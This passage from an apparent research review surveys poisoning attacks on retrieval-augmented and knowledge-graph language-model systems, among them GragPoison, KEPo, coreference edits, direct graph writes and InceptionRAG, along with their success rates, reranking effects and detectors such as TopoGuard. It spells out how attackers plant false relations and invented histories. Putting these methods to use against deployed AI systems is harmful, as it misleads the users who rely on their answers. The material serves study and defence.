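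For the same reason, the results on fake brands may not carry over to Salience Induction. A fake brand has no genuine record, so a search for independent evidence can reveal that something is wrong. But warfarin is a real drug, and every further search about it would confirm that vitamin K reverses it. To find the mistake, the agent would have to return to the first hop and check again what Pradaxa contains. Zhou and colleagues did not compare one search with several, but their counts suggest that the agent can leave the correct chain and still answer correctly. It left the chain on 120 questions and gave a wrong final answer on 91, so it apparently reached the right answer on at least 29, whether by recovering or by luck.

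## Poisoning knowledge graphs built from the documents

Some systems join facts from different documents before anyone asks a question. In graph-based RAG, a language model reads the whole corpus in advance and turns it into a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose labelled links are the relations between them. Part of the combination step therefore happens while the operator is building the graph, and an attacker can corrupt it there. (Some detectors also draw graphs of how similar the retrieved passages are, but those are a different kind of graph.)

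### From documents to a graph

Most of the attacks below target Microsoft's GraphRAG or the lighter open-source system LightRAG. Both cut the corpus into chunks and have a language model list and describe the entities and relations in each chunk. They then merge the lists, so two documents about the same company contribute to one node. The graphs can be large. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) built a graph with 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from two volumes of official guidance on UK building regulations, split into 850 chunks.

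GraphRAG also groups closely connected entities into communities and has the model summarise each one. To answer a question, "local search" finds the entities that best match it and follows their relations, favouring entities with many links, while "global search" uses the community summaries. The generator then receives entity and relation descriptions, summaries, original chunks or a mixture of these.

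Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, give an example of a two-hop path about Stuxnet, a piece of malware:

Stuxnet → uses → DLL injection → mitigated by → behaviour prevention on endpoints

The system follows both links to answer a question about mitigating Stuxnet. For a question about detecting it, the system follows the same first link and then a different second one. If an attacker redirects the first link to another technique, process hollowing, both answers can be wrong. The graph's advice about process hollowing may be accurate, but it does not apply to Stuxnet.

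### Resistance to ordinary poisoning

Liang and colleagues first tested PoisonedRAG, which plants the whole false answer, on about 300 questions from each of four datasets. They then tested GragPoison, an attack they designed for knowledge graphs.

| Questions answered wrongly (%) | MuSiQue | Geography | Medicine | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | 88.4 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 97.4 |
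| PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | 57.6 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| PoisonedRAG on LightRAG | 59.6 | 61.9 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| GragPoison on GraphRAG | 89.2 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 96.4 |
| GragPoison on LightRAG | 89.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 94.7 |

Two explanations have been proposed for why PoisonedRAG works less well on graphs. First, the model that extracts the relations may drop part of a planted claim, or extract the genuine version instead when both are in the same chunk. Second, a claim that survives extraction tends to end up on a node with few links, which ranks low in the search.

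These rates count every wrong answer, including any that the system would have given with a clean corpus, so they may understate how well graphs resist ordinary poisoning. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only answers that supported the attacker's target and found a larger gap. PoisonedRAG's success rate averaged 79.8% on ordinary RAG, 40.1% on GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% on its global search.

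### GragPoison

The attacker in GragPoison can add text to the corpus but cannot see the corpus or the graph. The attacker uses a language model to infer the chain of relations behind each target question, then picks the relation that the most questions share. The attacker sets those questions aside and repeats the selection with the rest until every question depends on at least one chosen relation.

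For each chosen relation, the attacker plants a competing false relation that leads to a different entity of the same type, and presents it as a recent change. The attacker then plants supporting relations around that entity, which give it more links and so a higher rank. By default, the attacker uses three versions of the false relation and five supporting entities, with at most 30 tokens in each piece of text.

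When GPT-4o wrote the text, the attack needed 105 to 133 planted tokens per question, compared with 138 to 165 for PoisonedRAG. Each poisoned relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. This efficiency depends on the questions sharing relations, and Liang and colleagues built their test sets so that many did.

The saving in text mostly disappears when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer to each question, because each answer then needs its own supporting text. In that test, GragPoison succeeded on 73.8% to 95.0% of questions but used more text than PoisonedRAG on two of the four sets. PoisonedRAG's reported success rates are the same as in the table above, which could be right only if every wrong answer it caused was the target answer.

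The supporting text also makes it hard to tell whether the system combines a false fact with a genuine one. In the Stuxnet example, one supporting passage names both the false technique and a way to detect it, so it answers the detection question by itself. Using three supporting relations instead of none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. Some of that gain may come from the higher rank, as Liang and colleagues argue, and some from planting a complete answer.

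Later tests gave lower figures. When Chen and colleagues ran GragPoison as a baseline, it averaged 53.8% on GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% on global search. In the thesis by He, a version adapted to LightRAG and the building guidance succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, compared with 33 for text in the style of PoisonedRAG. But this version omitted the claim that the false relation was more recent. In the original experiments, removing that claim lowered success by 18.3 points on average, more than removing any other element of the wording. The thesis is therefore better evidence about false relations in general than about GragPoison.

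### KEPo's false history

KEPo presents the false claim as the latest event in an invented history. The attacker asks the system the target question and takes a fact and a date from its genuine answer. A language model then invents a series of events leading from that fact to the target answer, and an earlier situation that led to the fact. In the pump example, the planted document might trace Corvane from an invented early workshop, through its real years in Leeds, to a recent move to Bristol. Because the document includes the genuine fact, the false claim attaches to a well-connected part of the graph.

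The attacker must be able to query the system and plant text, but does not need to see the graph. The table gives averages over MuSiQue and two datasets made for graph-based systems, one about stories and one about medicine.

| Average success (%) | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
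| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 61.7 |

Global search is harder to poison, probably because a small amount of planted text has little effect on which community summaries match the question. Linking the planted documents for several similar questions added only one or two points on the graph-based systems.

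Chen and colleagues explain the attack through conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising new text Y is after known text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

where |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. They argue that a gradual history is less surprising than a bare false claim and so fits into the graph better. But they assume this instead of measuring it, and part of the calculated reduction comes from length alone. If the history doubles the number of tokens, the exponent goes from −1/l to −1/(2l), which lowers the perplexity even if the probability p stays the same.

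Their ablation is better evidence that the history matters. On the story questions, removing both halves of the history cut the attack's success rate in LightRAG's local search from 63.3% to 36.6%. But the model may not be combining documents, because a single planted document contains the whole history and the target answer.

He tried a similar idea with fabricated amendments to three building rules. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as current, but none counted as a success for the attacker, because the answers also quoted the old value. A reader who followed one of these answers would still have used the wrong number.

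### Editing a few words

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that edit existing documents without adding new ones. One is meant to make the system give the attacker's answer to particular questions, and the other to damage the graph as a whole.

In the targeted attack, the attacker looks for a community where a small edit should have a large effect, using the score

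V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the target entity's degree, the number of links it has within the community. C measures how often the entity lies on the shortest path between two others, and L is the length of the community's summary. A language model then rewrites the facts or tone of a few chunks around that entity. The attack produced the desired answer for 89.5% to 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles on financial crises.

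Wen and colleagues say that the attacker cannot see the finished graph, but D, C and L all describe it, so in practice the attacker would have to build a similar graph from the source documents. The edits averaged 155, 325 and 334 words for the three documents, and the headline figure of 48 words was the minimum.

The broader attack targets coreference, the use of different words for the same thing. If one sentence names a company and the next calls it "the firm", the system must recognise that both refer to the same entity to merge them. The attacker makes such references vaguer, for example by replacing a pronoun with an ambiguous noun phrase. The sentence still reads naturally, but the system may put its facts on a separate node, which breaks any path that runs through the entity.

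The attacker has to read and edit the source text but needs to know only that the system builds a graph from it. Wen and colleagues changed 60 of 134,072 words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 words in *The Little Prince*. They report that accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both. The test had 20 to 30 questions per document, so the fall on GraphRAG could amount to nine questions.

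The changes to the graph are harder to interpret. If entities had mostly split, the number of nodes should have risen, but it fell in all four graphs. In the GraphRAG version of the war article, changing 60 words apparently removed about 150 of the 347 original nodes, leaving 56%. Some of that turnover may be ordinary variation, since a language model can extract different entities from the same text on different runs. Wen and colleagues report no control in which they rebuilt the graph from unedited text.

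They also did not test the opposite error, in which two different entities are merged into one node. That could create false paths instead of breaking true ones, because facts about one entity would lead to facts about the other.

### Writing to the graph directly

An attacker with access to the graph can poison it directly, without changing the documents. In *RAG Safety* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues give the example of the film *Manchester by the Sea*, shot in a Massachusetts town. Adding one link from Manchester to England, which would be correct for the English city, completes a false path from the film to the United Kingdom.

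The attacker in this study can read the graph and add to it, but cannot delete anything and does not know the correct answers. One language model suggests five plausible wrong answers to each question, and a second suggests chains of relations that might lead to an answer. The attacker follows each chain through genuine facts up to the last step, then adds a link to a wrong answer. If the genuine facts run out earlier, the attacker adds the missing links too. The attacker can add at most 20 facts per question, and the graphs average about 4,200 facts.

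This is the closest graph equivalent of the pump example, because a genuine first step leads to a planted second one. One question asks what language is spoken in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The graph correctly links Bachelet to Chile, and the attacker links Chile to Italian, among other languages. But about 65% of the questions in WebQSP, one of the two test sets, need only one step, and for those the added fact states a wrong answer directly.

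Zhao and colleagues tested four systems. On WebQSP, the F1 score, which here measures how well the list of answers matches the correct list, fell from 70.3 to 38.1 for RoG. The other three lost between 6 and 17 points. The attacker used RoG's own model to suggest the chains of relations, which partly explains RoG's larger drop.

Many of the damaged responses still included a correct answer. In the Bachelet case, RoG answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, and Spanish was correct. The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 85.9% to 75.6%.

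The added facts reached the generator much more often than they affected the answer. The systems retrieved at least one added fact for over 90% of questions, but on the harder test set, SubgraphRAG used a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one.

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) wrote false facts into a graph of software code with 42 million nodes. Three added nodes described a safety check that did not exist. When nine models queried this data through a tool and had to say whether the code was protected, they accepted the false check in all 269 completed trials. When given an open-ended request to analyse the code's security, three of the models accepted it in 3% to 55% of trials. The 269 trials all used the same scenario, and the graph held no genuine evidence against the false check, so these trials show how consistently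 models accept an unopposed claim.

### Reach and persistence

Even without a graph, a false passage can affect several questions. The notice that Corvane has moved to Bristol would matter for any question that depends on Corvane's address. In ordinary RAG, however, the retriever has to find both that notice and the right companion passage for each question. A graph stores the connection once, and later searches can follow it. But the planted claim must first survive extraction and merging, steps that ordinary RAG does not have.

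Of the attacks that work through documents, the coreference edits probably affect the most questions, but they cannot make the system give an answer the attacker chose. GragPoison had no measurable effect on a random sample of questions it did not target. In He's experiment, poisoning the text lowered accuracy on other questions by 4.0 points, with a confidence interval from a 0.7-point gain to a 9.1-point loss.

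False claims can also be harder to remove from a graph. In ordinary RAG, an operator who deletes a planted passage keeps it out of every later answer. In a graph, the model has copied the claim into descriptions of entities and relations, which may carry no record of their source. When He used a filter that kept every planted chunk out of the prompt, the system still gave the attacker's value in 5 of 216 runs. In a later batch, He inspected the prompts for two such questions and found the planted claim in the graph's descriptions every time.

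Genuine information reached the system's answers in the same way. When He left a real amendment off the list of approved documents, the system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on it, compared with 3 when the amendment was not in the corpus.

Rebuilding the graph from a cleaned corpus should remove a false claim. According to Liang and colleagues, GraphRAG needs a full rebuild whenever the corpus changes. If an attacker writes directly to the database, there is no document to clean. None of these studies measured how long a false relation lasts in a system in regular use.

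### Defences tested on graphs

Checks on the wording of documents or questions did little to stop these attacks. Paraphrasing the question lowered GragPoison's success by at most 2.9 points. A filter for unusual text did no better than chance when GPT-4o had written the planted passages. Against Wen and colleagues' edits, no detector found more than 12% of the altered text. None of the three defences Chen and colleagues tried on KEPo lowered its success by more than 0.6 points, but two of them look for planted instructions, which KEPo does not use.

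Rating passages for trustworthiness helped more. When Liang and colleagues labelled each planted passage 3 out of 5 and each genuine one 5 out of 5, GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. This defence assumes that the operator already knows which sources are doubtful.

He measured three defences against the adapted graph attack, along with their costs:

| Defence (all figures in %) | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Other questions correct |
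|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 42 | 90 |
| Favour approved documents | 2 | 0 | 86 | 92 |
| Check relations against known values | 17 | 0 | 45 | 87 |
| Check the answer against its citations | 5 | 72 | 5 | 15 |

Checking citations stopped the attack mainly by making the system refuse to answer. Checking relations had no clear effect, partly because the planted text often made a false claim about where a rule applied, which cannot be checked against a table of correct numbers. Favouring approved documents worked best, but another version of that filter lowered accuracy on a clean graph by 32 points. The filter also identifies documents by their source and file contents and does not check whether they are true, so it would accept a document that an attacker had edited before the operator approved it.

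For direct attacks on the database, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that read-only access removed the attacker's main route. Letting agents compare the graph with other tools reduced acceptance of the false data from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Earlier snapshots of the graph exposed newly added nodes, but they did not help when the attacker changed the properties of an existing node. The models treated the change as an ordinary software update and still accepted it in at least 96.6% of trials.

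## When the attacks succeed and when they fail

A compositional attack succeeds only if all of its pieces appear together in the model's context. The model must then draw the false inference from them and base its answer on that inference rather than on other text in the context or information learned in training.

### Getting every piece into the prompt

If each piece has an independent 0.9 chance of retrieval, the probability of retrieving both pieces of a two-piece attack is 0.9² = 0.81, and the probability of retrieving all five pieces of a five-piece attack is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An attack that needed all five pieces would therefore fail at the retrieval stage on about 41% of questions.

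In practice, the pieces are rarely retrieved independently. Pieces written for the same question share its vocabulary, so a retriever that ranks one highly will probably rank the others highly too. If the pieces were always retrieved or missed together, the joint rate would equal the single-piece rate of 90%, however many there were. If no two pieces were ever missed on the same question, the joint rate would be 80% for two pieces and 50% for five.

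In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and colleagues found that their default retriever ranked both planted passages in the top ten for every question on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and for 95.0% of questions on MS-MARCO. Two other retrievers did so for 96% to 100% of questions. Missing passages therefore explain only a minority of the attack's failures. On MS-MARCO, the full attack failed on 16.7% of questions, but a planted passage was missing from the top ten for only 5.0%.

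These rates are high because each planted passage opens with the user's question and ends with a list of the question's keywords. To test a less exact match, Zhang and colleagues had a language model reword each question five ways. The retriever still returned both passages at least 99.8% of the time, but the rewording was mild in the published example, where all five versions keep "Chicago Fire", the season number and the word "episode" or "episodes". An attacker who knew only the general topic would probably do worse.

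An attacker who relies on a genuine passage for half of the inference can't add the question to that passage to help it get retrieved. Dahal and Xiong tested this kind of attack on 311 HotpotQA questions, planting one passage for each and relying on a passage already in the corpus for the other half. The top five retrieved passages included both the planted passage and the intended genuine one for only 149 questions (48%).

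Only those 149 questions could have produced a strict case under the four-context test, because removing the genuine passage matters only if it was retrieved. Seven of them (4.7%) did. Perfect retrieval might have doubled the number of strict cases, but on most questions the model would still have resisted the attack or fallen for it without needing both passages.

Micro-Collaborative Poisoning can't depend on all five of its documents reaching the model together. Pereira and colleagues had their systems retrieve at most five passages, so all five documents could reach the model only if no genuine passages were retrieved. In agentic RAG, the parts of an attack can arrive in different searches if the system keeps what it found earlier.

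### Chunking and reranking

Many systems add a reranker between the retriever and the generator. A reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores the pair, instead of comparing separate vectors. This is slower, so the reranker scores only the retriever's best candidates and sends a few of them to the generator.

Two studies tested poisoning against systems with this extra step. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cut the documents into short chunks. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained two rerankers on 1,000 harmless questions and had each choose five passages from a hundred. The table gives results on Natural Questions.

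| Attack | Generator | Success without a reranker (%) | Success with a reranker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o | 88.2 | 13.3 (with chunking) |
| Adapted attack, Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o | 92.8 | 92.2 (with chunking) |
| Prompt injection, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 67.2 | 2.4 and 4.6 |
| PoisonedRAG, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 72.6 | 34.8 and 31.6 |
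| Adapted attack, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 82.2 | 72.2 and 71.0 |

Reranking greatly weakened attacks that were not designed for it and improved answers when there was no attack. In the study by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on the clean corpus rose from 33.4% to 37.4% with one reranker and 41.4% with the other. They appended the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted passage gained little from copying the question.

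Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that attracts the retriever from the part that carries the false claim. Nie and colleagues measure the loss with a signal retention rate:

SRR = (highest similarity between the question and any chunk) / (similarity between the question and the whole document)

For PoisonedRAG, the median rate was 0.32 with chunks of 128 characters (about 20 words). With 512 characters it was about 0.71, just above the 0.70 at which they found rerankers reliably keep a chunk. Many systems use much longer chunks. Pereira and colleagues compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens in their study of direct poisoning, and neither chunk size nor overlap was among the five strongest influences on any retrieval measure. Chunking probably matters much less at ordinary lengths, and reranking may account for most of the fall from 88.2% to 13.3%.

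Both adapted attacks regained most of the lost success by tuning each planted passage to state the target answer directly and read as complete on its own. A version that Yang and colleagues wrote without access to the reranker still succeeded on 63.0% and 66.8% of questions.

These results are for passages that contain the whole false claim, and may not apply to compositional attacks. A passage that only links two subjects contains no answer, so a reranker that favours direct answers might drop it. If the attacker rewrote it to state the answer, the attack would no longer be compositional. Appending the question to every candidate should also cancel much of *InceptionRAG*'s retrieval advantage.

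However, answering a genuine multi-hop question also requires passages that do not contain the final answer. For example, the page that lists Corvane as the maker of the Tarrow pump does not give the location of Corvane's head office. A reranker strict enough to reject the attacker's linking passage might reject that page too, and training the reranker to keep such pages might lead it to keep the attacker's passage as well. Neither study tested *InceptionRAG*, and Zhang and colleagues ran it without a reranker.

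### Correct passages in the same prompt

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that *InceptionRAG* succeeded even though genuine passages outnumbered planted ones four to one. But a genuine passage competes with the target answer only if it helps answer the question, and they do not report how many of the eight genuine passages did.

Planting more copies raised the success rate. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the rate was above 91% with one passage of each kind and approached 100% with more. With five of each, the planted passages could fill all ten places, leaving the model with little or no competing evidence. Results at that end of the range therefore can't show whether repetition makes the false inference more convincing.

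Pereira and colleagues show the competition more clearly because they recorded correct answers and refusals as well as successful attacks. Each response counted as one of the three, so a rise in one means an equal total fall in the other two. The table shows average effects in percentage points. The figures with asterisks are not in the paper but can be calculated from the other two in the row.

| Change | Correct answer | Target answer | No answer |
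|---|---|---|---|
| Add a clean copy of the database | +12.4 | −8.4 | −4.0 |
| Poison that copy as well | −11.6 | +11.0 | +0.6* |
| Retrieve five passages instead of two | −2.0* | +7.6 | −5.6 |
| Use gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | −2.4 | +8.8 | −6.4 |

A clean copy gave the system no new facts but still increased the number of correct answers, partly by pushing the highest-ranked planted passage down by 1.7 places on average. Poisoning the copy reversed almost all of that gain.

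Retrieving more passages made more attacks succeed, mostly in cases where the model would otherwise have refused to answer. The number of correct answers changed little. The longer context apparently gave the model enough material to attempt an answer. Operators who retrieve more passages to dilute the poisoned ones may therefore see more attacks succeed, at least when several planted documents are further down the ranking.

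A conflict is also harder to detect when one side must be inferred. In the *Chicago Fire* example, neither planted passage alone contradicts a genuine passage that gives the true number of episodes. The model has to draw the false conclusion from them before it can detect the conflict.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included conflicts of this kind among its 5,781 test cases. The seven models tested had trouble resolving conflicts between passages and consistently favoured evidence that came earlier in the prompt. This could help an attacker whose passages copy the question, because many systems place the highest-ranked passages first. The models' internal activity showed some signs of the conflicts, so a model may detect a contradiction and still fail to resolve it correctly.

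*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that nine of 12 models lost more than 40% of their exact-match score when misleading text conflicted with evidence from a knowledge graph. These results come from tests that required the models to combine the two kinds of evidence.

### The model's own knowledge

A model may also have learned the correct answer in training, but this often gives little protection. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a single source contradicted what the models had learned, four of the five models followed the source at least 94% of the time. Certainty about the learned answer made little difference, with rates of 96.7% to 100% where they were least certain and 94.0% to 98.7% where they were most certain.

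Other studies have found the opposite problem. In one example from *CoRect* (2026), a document correctly dates the start of the right-to-buy scheme to 1980, but models answer 1979 from memory. The paper analyzed the models' internal processing and found that early layers reflected the document but later layers overrode it.

How the false claim is written may explain part of the difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier work in which models tended to resist passages made by swapping one name for another, because such passages are incoherent, but followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The result for fluent passages is probably more relevant to planted documents, since attackers usually have a language model write fluent text.

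These experiments used claims that directly contradict the model's knowledge. An attacker who splits a claim can base part of it on something the model knows nothing about, such as the episode count of an invented series. Then only the link to the real series, or the final conclusion, can conflict with what the model knows. In a company's private document collection, the model may have no relevant knowledge at all.

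The instructions to the model matter too. Zhang and colleagues told it to answer "based on context", which is common in RAG but discourages the model from using what it learned in training. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would resist if it were told to check the documents against what it learned in training.

### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the planted passages can mislead only a model that can connect them. Their main evidence is that *InceptionRAG* succeeded on 46.0% of Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B and 88.0% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

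These models differ in more than reasoning ability. They come from different developers, Llama 2 is considerably older, and differences in their training affect how well they follow instructions and use long prompts. A weak model can also fail to give the target answer without resisting the attack, because it misreads the passages or ignores the required format. The paper reports the cost of tuning the added text only for GPT-3.5, Gemini and Grok 4 Fast, and does not make clear whether Llama 2 was tested with text tuned against it.

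The results for the three larger models don't support the claim well either. Averaged over the three test sets, the full attack succeeded on 82% of questions with GPT-3.5, 84% with Grok 4 Fast and 87% with Gemini. Without the added text, the rates were 43%, 46% and 49%, respectively. Grok was running in its reasoning mode and GPT-3.5 is a much older model, so if reasoning ability were the main cause, the attack should have succeeded much more often with Grok.

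In Dahal and Xiong's 311-question test, the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, was harder to mislead than Llama 3 8B. They tested the 8B model with two retrievers, Contriever and BGE, then gave the 70B model the contexts from Contriever.

| Number of questions out of 311 | 8B, Contriever | 8B, BGE | 70B, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answer, clean corpus | 53 | 66 | 111 |
| Target in answer, clean corpus | 10 | 8 | 8 |
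| Target in answer, poisoned corpus | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Strict compositional cases | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Planted passage enough by itself | 17 | 12 | 14 |

The difference between seven strict cases and none is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally prone to such errors, all seven would come from the same model only about 1.6% of the time. But changing the retriever while keeping the small model reduced the number nearly as much, from seven to two. The 70B model was also compressed, with its parameters stored at 4-bit precision, and came from a slightly later release of Llama.

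The larger model may still have joined facts, even though it produced no strict cases. A model that had learned in training that Corvane makes the Tarrow pump could combine that fact with the false notice about Bristol and give the target answer without the genuine product page. The four-context test would classify this as a passage that works alone, even though the model had combined two facts. Larger models memorize more, and HotpotQA's facts come from Wikipedia, which is in most models' training data. The planted passage was enough by itself in 78% of the 70B model's target answers and 63% of the 8B model's. This fits the explanation, but there are too few cases to establish it.

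Both sets of results make sense if capability affects two separate steps. Let j be the probability that the model draws the false inference, and a the probability that it then accepts the conclusion over the competing evidence. The attack succeeds with probability

s = j × a

An attack on a small model with j = 0.5 and a = 0.8 would succeed 40% of the time. A larger model might draw the inference more often, with j = 0.9. If it accepts the conclusion just as readily, the success rate rises to 72%. If it is also better at weighing the conclusion against genuine passages, with a = 0.3, the rate falls to 27%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that better reasoning can raise or lower the success rate.

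In *InceptionRAG*, one planted passage states the link outright, so even a moderately capable model can follow the argument. The added text and repeated attempts make the model more likely to accept the conclusion. A more capable model may follow both the argument and the instructions in the added text more reliably.

The test by Dahal and Xiong gives the model much less help. A fixed planted passage has to connect with a genuine passage written for another purpose, and nothing tells the model to connect them. The genuine passage may also lead towards the correct answer. The 70B model gave exactly correct answers to about twice as many questions on the clean corpus, so it was probably better at following the genuine chain or could already answer without it.

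Other comparisons are also mixed. Generative Montage worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1 models, while Salience Induction worked against all five model families tested. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* reports that reasoning models handled most conflicts better than non-reasoning models, and that smaller models lost much more accuracy in several settings. But the reasoning models also appeared to rely more on text, which could make them more susceptible when the text is the misleading source.

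Some differences between models have little to do with reasoning. In the experiments by Pereira and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave the target answer more often than Llama 4 Scout, mostly because Llama 4 Scout refused more often. A model that refuses whenever the documents look weak will seem robust on this measure, even if it is no better at recognising a false inference.

### Current models and real systems

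None of the models in these comparisons is among the strongest available in late 2026. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that an attack that succeeds on cheaper models by merely asserting a wrong answer may weaken on frontier models, because they may check retrieved claims against their own knowledge more thoroughly. Its own attack therefore names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. Splitting the claim might also avoid this check, since the text would not state the conclusion, but only if the model doesn't check the conclusion after drawing it.

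Zhang and colleagues used public test sets, and neither they nor Dahal and Xiong attacked live systems. The attacker in *InceptionRAG* also had advantages that a real one might lack, including the text of the question and thousands of trial queries. An operator could limit those queries or notice the unusual traffic, and users could word the question in ways the attacker had not expected.

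## Detecting a misleading set of passages

Many operators screen retrieved passages before they reach the generator. The simplest filters compute a score f(q, d) from the question q and one passage d, and remove the passage if the score crosses a threshold. Because these filters score each passage separately, they cannot detect a signal that exists only in the relationships between passages.

In the pump example, neither the genuine profile of Corvane nor the planted notice about Bristol mentions the pump. A filter might still recognise the notice as false. But if the Bristol passage were a true description of an unrelated company also called Corvane, it would contain nothing false, and only a comparison with the product page could show that it concerns a different firm.

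### Five filters against InceptionRAG

Zhang and colleagues tested *InceptionRAG* against five published filters. Two of them judge each passage separately:

- FilterRAG, from *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), has a small model answer the question from each passage and measures how concentrated the answer-related words are in that passage.
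- RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asks a language model whether each passage leads to a wrong answer that a user has reported.

The other three compare the passages in some way:

- AVFilter, from Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, removes passages that receive an unusually large share of the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input as it writes.
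- MIS, from *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), maps which documents contradict each other and keeps the largest set without a contradiction.
- RAGDefender, from Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, looks for a group of passages that resemble one another unusually closely.

| InceptionRAG's success rate (%) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
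| AVFilter | 72.3 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| MIS | 56.5 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| RAGForensics | 48.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| FilterRAG | 40.6 | 15.3 | 57.0 |
| RAGDefender | 28.9 | 24.4 | 42.3 |

Every filter helped on each of the three test sets, but none came close to stopping the attack on all of them. The same filters did better against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32.3% to 1.0%.

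FilterRAG and RAGForensics, which check one passage at a time, roughly halved the attack's success rate on Natural Questions. Either the planted passages showed some trace of the attack on their own, or the filters also removed many ordinary passages. The first explanation is plausible, since one of the planted passages contains both the user's question and the target answer. RAGForensics also relies on someone first reporting the wrong answer, which gives it an advantage that a live system would lack.

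RAGDefender may have done well because both planted passages repeat the question and its keywords, which makes them resemble each other. This resemblance is unrelated to the false argument, and it would be absent from an attack that relied on a genuine passage for half of the argument.

The attacker in these tests could retry with the filter in place, so the rates may overstate how often a single fixed attack would get through. Zhang and colleagues report that 90.4% of successful attacks on Natural Questions survived AVFilter, but this figure looks wrong. The success rate was 88.0% without the filter and 72.3% with it, whereas 90.4% of 88.0% is 79.6%.

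A filter can lower the attack success rate and still remove passages needed for a correct answer. For single-step questions, RAGDefender divides the passages into two clusters and treats one cluster as planted, so it always flags at least one passage, even when the corpus is clean. For multi-hop questions, Kim and colleagues instead compute each passage's mean and median similarity to the others and count the passages that exceed the overall figures on both. Genuine passages about the same bridge entity may also resemble each other more than they resemble the distractors, and removing one would break the reasoning chain.

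### Scoring the whole set as a graph

TopoGuard, the detector that Dahal and Xiong designed for split-knowledge attacks, gives one score to the whole set of retrieved passages. It measures how easily the set falls into two unrelated groups:

1. Split the passages into sentences and compute an embedding x for each. Every sentence becomes a node in a graph.
2. Link each sentence to its four nearest neighbours. The weight of a link is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, with negative values set to zero: wᵢⱼ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)).
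3. Put the weights in a matrix W and each node's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix D. Then compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).
4. Find the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, called λ₂. (The smallest is always 0.) If the graph is already in separate pieces, λ₂ is 0, and if only weak links hold two parts together, λ₂ is close to 0.
5. Compute the score s = 1 − min(λ₂, 1), and flag the set if s exceeds a threshold chosen from honest questions.

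Suppose there are two documents of three sentences each, all six sentences are linked, and sentences in the same document have a similarity of 0.6. If sentences in different documents have similarity b, then

λ₂ = 6b / (1.2 + 3b)

With b = 0.3, λ₂ is about 0.86 and the score is 0.14. With b = 0.05, λ₂ falls to 0.22 and the score rises to 0.78.

The main experiments used sets of six sentences. With four neighbours for each sentence, the graph keeps at least 12 of the 15 possible links, so the score depends mostly on how strong the links are. That may be why the plain average similarity between sentences does fairly well as a detector.

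Dahal and Xiong recommend a version that gives 40% of the weight to λ₂ and 60% to a measure of how few named entities, such as people and places, the documents share. They tested it on 10,000 examples from HotpotQA and 3,000 from MuSiQue.

| All figures in % | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, recall at 1% FPR | MuSiQue, AUROC | MuSiQue, recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2, a content filter | 54.0 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 1.3 |
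| Llama 3 8B as a judge | 50.0 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
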